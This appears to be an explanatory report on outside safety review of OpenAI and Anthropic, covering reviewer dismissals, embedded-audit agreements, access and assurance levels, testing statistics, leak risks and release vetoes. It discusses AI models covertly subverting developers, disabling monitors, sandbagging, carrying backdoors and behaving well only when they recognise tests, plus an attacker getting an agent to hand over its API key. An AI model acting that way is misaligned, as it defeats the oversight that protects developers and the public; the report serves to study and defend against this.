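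OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It also said it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

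The researchers gave their accounts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders could now be fired next, without being told why.

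On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They also warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that they would not discuss individual employment matters in public. They agreed with the letter on monitoring, and said that many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations and that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

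Neither side has published anything that would settle the dispute. OpenAI did not describe the further breach, and Mowshowitz points out that it did not claim to have told the three what the breach was. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish details, since they could include the secrets it accuses the three of mishandling. But embedded review depends on employees who are willing to talk. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage staff, who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outside reviewers but not what OpenAI counted as a breach.

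### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It called them a first phase, focused on alignment and on safeguards for models in training and in internal use. Reviewers can therefore examine models well before a release decision, as METR had urged. OpenAI and each reviewer decide together what access the reviewer needs for an assessment. This can include saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible.

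Apollo's agreement is the one that outsiders know most about, because Apollo published many of its terms. It is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the plan in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

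- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- if a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

To test the first claim, Apollo can look at the data and rewards OpenAI used in training and records of changes it made along the way, and can put its own questions to intermediate versions of a model. This gives better evidence than testing only the finished model, which may recognise that it is being tested. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if supplying it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything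 merely because it makes the company look bad.

METR's agreement with OpenAI provides for two assessments. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities and can design new experiments as it learns more, within that one run and the agreed resources. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. The second assessment, which the two had agreed only in preliminary form, would be another attempt to get past the systems that monitor agents.

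ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to find what they miss and how to improve them. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study models' internal computations during training and help OpenAI find and correct faults. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

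Goodfire's role is therefore closer to consultancy than to review, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. It can still be useful, because OpenAI can fix a fault found during training sooner than one found in a later audit. But the public should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

In many cases OpenAI approves each member of a reviewer's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo can suggest employees. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees on the list can talk to Apollo knowing that the company has allowed it, which some may value after the dismissals. But the employees most likely to know about a problem that OpenAI has overlooked, or would like to hide, may not be on the list.

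### From a finding to a published report

At Anthropic, METR decides what to write about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, whereas Anthropic held a veto over METR's review in March.

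METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that a company without a veto can still remove substantive analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is not obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture. METR began the study two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so other rules may have applied. If the new terms do permit such redactions, their narrow categories are wider than the published examples suggest.

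Despite the redactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal deployment and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if a conclusion rests on it, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affected its conclusions and how much it limits readers' ability to judge them. It can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

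On paper, both METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can say that a redaction mattered, but the two companies' terms differ in what they may redact. OpenAI's rule on confidential information covers far more than a list of categories would, because nearly everything inside a company that outsiders have not seen is confidential. OpenAI may not remove a passage because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find it hard to prove that this was the motive. A dispute about whether a passage contains customer data is easier to settle.

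Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which is called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

A good argument for this rule is that employees can be mistaken or out of date, so a formal confirmation is stronger evidence than an unnamed person's remark. METR similarly asked OpenAI to confirm the assumptions behind its GPT-5 tests, but it did so to strengthen its own conclusions. Apollo cannot publish without an attestation unless it finds other evidence, so OpenAI can limit what the public learns by declining to answer.

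Neither company's reported terms name an arbitrator for disagreements about access or redaction, though a reviewer can complain in public and, at Anthropic, can say that it thinks a redaction was wrong. The reported terms also don't include a cooling-off period before a reviewer can take a job with the company or a competitor. METR now works with both companies, so any ban on serving two at once can apply only to individual staff.

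| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR in the top tier; SecureBio in the first; Faculty at an early stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | METR: the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims, tests or training runs, different for each reviewer |
| Team and duration | METR: six people | Apollo: six people for four months |
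| Choice of people | Anthropic chooses the organisations | OpenAI chooses the organisations and in many cases approves each team member |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues | Apollo: employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | First tier needs approval; second and third do not | Apollo publishes its own conclusions after any redactions |
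| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the reviewer say a redaction mattered? | METR: yes, and it can dispute the redaction | Apollo: yes, and it can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| What employees say | No attestation rule reported | Apollo needs an attestation or independent evidence |
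| Arbitrator | None reported | None reported |
| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |

### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a developer plans a red-teaming exercise to test whether a new model will try to disable its monitors. The team runs out of time and skips it, and the company starts using the model internally anyway. An engineer mentions this to a reviewer over lunch.

At Anthropic, METR's staff could ask the engineer for details, look for records of the test, and question other people on the team. If the evidence supported the engineer's account, METR could report that Anthropic had skipped the test and explain why this weakened the case that the model was safe. It would not need approval, and a skipped test is not in any of the categories Anthropic has said it excludes. Anthropic might still redact part of the account, for instance if it had asked its lawyers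 about the decision, but METR could then tell readers that material on that point was missing. METR would also have to protect the engineer, because a detailed account of something only five people knew would narrow down who had spoken. The public would probably learn that the test had not taken place, though perhaps not all the reasons.

If the engineer told SecureBio instead, and the test concerned biological weapons, SecureBio could include the fact in its draft, but Anthropic could refuse to approve the report. The reported terms don't give a first-tier reviewer the right to announce such a refusal, so the public might learn nothing.

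At OpenAI, if the engineer was not on Apollo's approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, and the engineer might well drop the subject. If the engineer was on the list, Apollo could hear the full account but could not yet publish it.

Apollo would then have two ways to publish that OpenAI had skipped the exercise. OpenAI could attest to it, in which case the public would be relying on the company's word. Or Apollo could look for evidence in the test records. It would have good grounds to ask for the results, because the exercise falls within its second claim, that strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion. But missing results would be weak proof, since the team might have run the test under another name or stored the results elsewhere. OpenAI might also withhold the records on security grounds.

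Apollo could perhaps run the skipped test itself, since the agreement provides tools and computing power for its own experiments. This might be the most useful outcome for safety, because it would show whether the model tries to disable its monitors. It would not show that OpenAI had departed from its plan.

If OpenAI declined to attest and Apollo could not find independent evidence, Apollo could still report the refusal. How much the public would learn depends on the wording. An attentive reader would learn nearly everything from a report that OpenAI would not confirm whether it had run all its planned red teaming, but most readers would learn very little if Apollo wrote only that OpenAI had declined one attestation related to the second claim. Apollo's summary of its terms does not make clear which wording it could use.

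### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's terms are far from what Altman promised. She told Boise State Public Radio that the reviewers have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack, the internal staff messaging system. She compared their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what reviewers have overlooked.

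The lack of access to Slack may be a more serious limit than the lack of interviews. To learn about a problem through interviews, a reviewer has to know whom to interview and what to ask, but a reviewer reading message threads can come across problems they had never thought of. They can also see what people said before knowing that an outsider would read it. But internal messages also contain much that is unrelated to safety, including personal matters and trade secrets, so a company has legitimate reasons not to share all of them.

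Korbak argued after his dismissal that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors have the access of an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz also concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, although he welcomed them and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He noted that OpenAI presented them as part of its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have arranged the independent assessments that the Accord asks for, but Altman had promised more.

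Apollo does not claim to have the same access as an employee. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo wants that access for a truly independent assessment, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer tries to hide unfavourable information. It described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

In its defence, OpenAI said reviewers have the access they need for their particular tasks. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said reviewers can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for formal statements about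 things they have learned informally.

Task-based access lets METR study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in detail, and Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire will look at other parts of the company's work. Anthropic has so far given an employee's access only to METR. Having four reviewers makes it less likely that one reviewer's mistake will affect everything outsiders know about OpenAI. But the four have different assignments, so they will seldom check each other's conclusions, and OpenAI had a say in every assignment. A reviewer may hear about a serious problem outside these assignments only by chance, and then have no right to pursue it.

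The lack of standards only partly explains OpenAI's caution. By 16 November OpenAI could draw on METR's proposals, the reviewers' public letter and a month-old agreement at its closest competitor that gave six outsiders the kind of access Altman had promised.

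## What must a reviewer see, and how can secrets be protected?

What a reviewer needs to see depends on the claim they are checking. Suppose a developer says its new model is safe to release because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and because its safeguards would stop anyone who asked it to try. A reviewer with an ordinary customer account can test the safeguards but learns little about what the model could do without them. Checking the claim about the model's abilities takes deeper access, which also gives the reviewer more secrets that could leak.

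### From queries to interviews

Queries to the released model show whether the safeguards customers encounter block requests for attack code. Tests of a laboratory version can't show this, because the product may have different filters. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that refusals hide the model's abilities and that query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

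To check that the model cannot carry out the attack, the reviewer needs a version without safeguards. The developer can switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and supply a "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse requests. If that model also fails to carry out the attack, the failure is not due to refusal.

A model that fails an evaluation could be failing on purpose. A reviewer can read its raw chain of thought to check whether it tried and got stuck. A summary may leave out the sentence that matters, and even the full text can mislead if the model has learned in training not to write down its intentions.

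Checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, let a reviewer compare the model at different stages. If the developer claims that the last stage of training did not make the model more likely to deceive, a reviewer can ask the checkpoints from before and after that stage the same questions. With only the finished model, the reviewer could measure how often it deceives but not whether that stage made it deceive more.

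A reviewer with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers the model computes while working on a prompt) can look for behaviour that no prompt has yet brought out. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which testers could fail to find even after sending millions of prompts. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to detect from outputs alone, even for someone with the full training dataset. A reviewer who can retrain the model can also test whether a hostile user could restore an ability that safety training had suppressed.

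Documents and logs let a reviewer check that the developer ran the tests it reported, ran them on the version it released, and did not leave out bad results. The reviewer could not establish this by testing the model, however extensively.

Interviews help reviewers check whether staff follow the written procedure. For example, a log might show that the safety team approved a release at six in the evening, and an interview might reveal that the team had received the test results only an hour earlier.

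One kind of access is a poor substitute for another. A reviewer who has the weights but no documents can't tell whether the developer left out a bad result, and a reviewer who has every document but no model has to take the reported results on trust.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they think match the different standards in the code.

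Access Level 1 (AL1) gives reviewers the model's outputs, its chain of thought, checkpoints and versions without safeguards. They also receive basic information, such as the developer's instructions to the model and a list of the model's safeguards. Reviewers have at least 20 working days for the review. They can conclude that standard methods revealed no obvious danger, which may be enough for a minor update.

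At AL2, reviewers can also retrain the model on their own data and see its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. The developer also describes its own tests in detail. If reviewers still find no danger, they can say that none appeared even after they adapted their tests and tried to bring it out through training. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for large jumps in capability and think developers can clearly offer it already.

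AL3 adds full access to activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 working days. Reviewers can then look inside the model for abilities it is holding back and judge the developer's results from the original transcripts. The paper suggests this level when, for example, a release decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026, its authors knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such access on a closed model.

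Practice had fallen short even of AL1. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week each. The embedded reviews of late 2026 are much longer, but more time does not by itself give reviewers access to activations.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how far the public can trust a reviewer's conclusion if the company has been careless or dishonest. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

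| Level | Typical length | What the reviewer can conclude | What the reviewer could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system, assuming the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
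| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has made no large undisclosed training run and no major false statement | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the reviewer mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the reviewer relies mainly on direct evidence, such as by repeating a sample of the company's tests, but still assumes that the sample is typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

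AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, which tracks how the company's chips have been used, so that a secret training run would leave some computing power unaccounted for. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies check the hardware itself and make unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-2 as expected to be achievable by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. METR's position inside Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. It goes further in some ways, since METR can read much of what staff write to each other, but the reported terms don't include the tamper-resistant computing records that AAL-3 requires.

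Deep access to a model may give reviewers little assurance about the company. A team could study one model's activations for a month and still not know whether the company was training another in secret.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A reviewer with too little access can easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. An agent's performance depends heavily on the software around it, which gives it tools and tracks its progress. Reviewers may need weeks to build and debug that software for a new model. If they have only one week, they may record a fault in their own software as the model's inability to do the task.

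Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model might solve a hacking exercise because the solution was in its training data, and a reviewer who can't search that data might report a skill the model doesn't have. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives a harmless example. GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for coding diagrams, but it may have trained on the many TikZ animals people have posted online, which would make the drawing less impressive.

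A reviewer who is short of time may also raise a false alarm, either because they could not repeat a test that gave one alarming result or because they did not know that the released product has a filter that blocks the behaviour. False alarms can delay a useful model and give the developer a reason to dismiss the next warning.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a reviewer runs an agent *n* times on a task in which it could switch off its monitor, and it never does. If *p* is the true rate at which the agent switches the monitor off, the probability of seeing no such failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%, because at any higher rate the reviewer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

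So 300 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. If each run takes four hours and the developer allows ten at a time, 300 runs take five days and 3,000 take fifty. Four weeks of testing around the clock would allow 1,680 runs, which, if none failed, would support a claim that the rate is below about 0.18%. If the developer allowed twenty runs at a time, the reviewer could finish all 3,000 in 25 days, within the same four weeks.

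Even a bound of 0.1% may be too high. If a company's agents did a million such tasks a day, a failure rate just under that would mean nearly 1,000 failures daily.

Log-probabilities can sometimes save a reviewer time. If the failure is a single word in a short answer, the reviewer can read that word's probability directly instead of waiting for the model to produce the word. This is much less useful for a four-hour task, where the agent could fail in many ways.

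The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. A reviewer who runs ten prompts thirty times each has 300 runs, but has effectively tested only ten cases if failure depends mainly on the prompt.

A worse problem arises if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of the reviewer's tests, then only about 30 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use then rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean runs put no bound on that rate.

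More testing time does not solve the problem of models recognising tests, but other kinds of access may help. Reviewers can check a model's chain of thought or activations for signs that it knows it is being tested. They can also read records of ordinary internal use, where the model had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception in tests might have reflected good behaviour or an ability to spot the tests. Charnock and colleagues think full internal transcripts could help distinguish these two explanations.

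### What could leak

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving reviewers deep access. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor a year behind that learned all the improvements could match a model's performance with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. A reviewer who works with several companies might accidentally pass on some of this know-how. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture to someone who analyses enough of them.

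For the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- model theft, in which someone takes the weights or trains a copy on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model;
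- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains a reviewer's login;
- access persistence, in which access remains open after the review has ended.

They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. Permission to change a model's internals was the riskiest, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards for every later user. Read-only access to the weights carried a high risk of theft. Queries and test results were among the safest overall, though no kind of access was free of risk. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts increased all the other risks.

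The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples don't involve safety reviewers. In one, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing AI trade secrets, and in another, a contractor left a folder about Anthropic's training open to the public.

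The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in 2023. The complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a much weaker one against letting reviewers work with weights that stay on the developer's machines.

RUSI also rated only the risks of giving access, not the risk that a reviewer with less access would miss dangers. A developer that used the ratings alone could therefore always lower its rated risk by showing reviewers less.

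### Rooms, roles and enclaves

The simplest protection is to keep the material where it is. Reviewers can run many tests by sending instructions and receiving results through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For more sensitive work, they can use monitored machines at the developer's offices. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes giving auditors access to weights in secure rooms like those used in the intelligence and nuclear industries, where visitors hand over their phones and the walls block sound and radio signals.

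Need-to-know rules limit what any one person can leak. A developer can give a reviewer a temporary account that opens only the files for one assignment, logs what they do and expires automatically. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar limits within the reviewer's own organisation. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by a codename, even among themselves. Staff practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR does *not* have access to a model can reveal information by elimination. Apollo Research treats every new project as secret by default and asks for reasons to make it less secret.

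Brundage and colleagues suggest copying the separated teams that companies use when negotiating a merger. A "clean team" sees the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse them. In an AI review, one person might examine the training method while another reads the incident logs. This limits the damage from a leak, but it can also hide a danger. If the logs show an agent concealing its mistakes and the training method rewarded concealment, only someone who sees both can make the connection. The lead reviewer therefore needs wider access than the rest of the team.

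Secure enclaves replace some of this trust with hardware. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner read the data inside. In principle, a developer could load its model and a reviewer could load tests, and only the agreed results would come out. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

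### When the reviewer is the target

These precautions also depend on the reviewer's own security. METR described its confidentiality measures in February 2026. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives a program access to a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use large amounts of computing and produce many odd errors. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

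In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. At about the same time, a bug in one of METR's public websites exposed a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from models to which METR had special access. METR took the site down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

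METR believes that the attackers never saw any sensitive information. It reached that conclusion through an investigation with its security consultants and showed its account to several AI companies before publishing, but nobody outside has published a check of it. Even if METR is right, the incidents give developers reason to worry. Holding several companies' secrets makes METR a more tempting target, and METR itself had put sensitive outputs in the wrong database.

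The incidents are also evidence for need-to-know rules. The stolen key gave access to very little because METR had kept the researcher away from sensitive models. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can.

Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers check a reviewer's security before granting access. This is sensible for weights and training methods, but requiring it for every query might exclude small reviewers.

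### Hiding the tests from the developer

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the model will then pass without becoming any safer. This can happen unintentionally, because the developer can record questions that reviewers send through its own interface, and the records may end up in later training data. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully private questions. Tests about weapons or hacking may also contain dangerous information.

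Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to look at activations that the owner wants to protect, while the owner wants to see the evaluator's private queries to make sure that nobody is copying the model.

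Some of RUSI's safeguards make it harder for reviewers to keep their tests secret from the developer. To prevent theft and reconstruction, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging reviewers' sessions and examining patterns in their queries. Both would help a developer detect theft, but they would also show it the tests. A developer could also see a new test that an embedded reviewer writes on a company laptop.

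One compromise would be to seal the logs and let a third party open them only if there were signs of a breach. The developer could still monitor the volume of queries without seeing the questions, and so detect some attempts to copy the model. Reviewers can also keep some tests in reserve and stop relying on those the developer has seen. But replacing tests is expensive, and a model trained on old questions may do better on new ones that resemble them.

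Reviewers also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers get, because a developer could offer a cautious version for testing and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Reviewers would have to trust whoever assigns the identifiers, so at AAL-2 they would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one customers get.

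An enclave could protect both the model and the tests, but only for work that a program can run and score. It would not help in an interview, because asking an engineer about a particular training run reveals to the company what the reviewer suspects.

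## Should a reviewer be able to delay or stop a release?

No outside reviewer can stop Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing a model. Under both companies' published safety frameworks, outsiders may test, comment and recommend, but the company's leaders decide. A reviewer could have much more power than that without having a veto.

### From advice to veto

| Power | How it would work | Who would make the final decision |
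|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The developer asks for the reviewer's opinion before deciding | The developer's executives |
| Report to the board | The reviewer takes findings straight to the directors | The developer's board, if it chooses to step in |
| Publication before release | The public can read the findings before the launch | The developer, with customers and the press watching |
| Written reply | The developer has to answer each objection before the launch | The developer |
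| Fixed delay | The reviewer can hold up the launch for, say, 30 days | The developer, once the time is up |
| Certificate | The developer cannot launch until the reviewer approves | The reviewer can refuse; the developer decides whether to launch a model that passes |
| Veto | The launch goes ahead unless the reviewer forbids it | The reviewer, for any model it forbids |

Consultation, reports, publication and written replies are all advisory, but they can still change the developer's decision. An executive may find it harder to ignore a warning that the directors have also read, and a court or a journalist can later compare the written replies with what happened.

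A certificate and a veto differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If the reviewer is overworked or short of evidence, a model that needs a certificate stays unreleased, while a model subject only to a veto is released. Requiring a certificate also gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence early, since any delay holds up the launch. If a veto expires on a deadline, the developer can delay handing over evidence until the deadline passes. But if several reviewers can issue certificates, a developer can take a rejected model to a more lenient one.

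### What the companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. They can assist the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, by giving an opinion on whether a proposed deployment is safe. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so this may change.

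Contract terms that OpenAI made public in November 2025 required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester with that contract could not warn the public before a launch unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI came closest to a written reply in the gpt-oss review, when it voluntarily gave its reasons for rejecting recommendations.

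Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They see any outside feedback available by then, but a full external review will normally arrive too late. The two executives have usually approved the report before Anthropic sends it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic sends it to external reviewers within a week of that, and they then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

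Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release, and they cover models already in public use. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but its policy's rules on external review apply only to risk reports.

Even then, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached it, so Ajeya Cotra's public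 view that the company seems to have crossed its threshold does not trigger a review. The Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic gave it in April along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

About once a year, Anthropic also has a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a release but would not judge whether approving it was the right decision.

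Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, in effect issuing a certificate. It recommends this for the whole industry but commits to much less on its own, because if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

### Committees and trustees

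Both companies have internal bodies with more formal power than any outside reviewer. OpenAI (2025) says its board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, so its members are directors of the organisation whose models they judge.

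Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. It argues that state attorneys general secured commitments covering decisions such as how quickly to resume training after the Hugging Face attack, and that the nonprofit must answer for those decisions. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the nonprofit is exercising enough oversight, because a committee that quietly delayed a launch would look much like one that had done nothing.

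Internal bodies also depend on the staff who gather their evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

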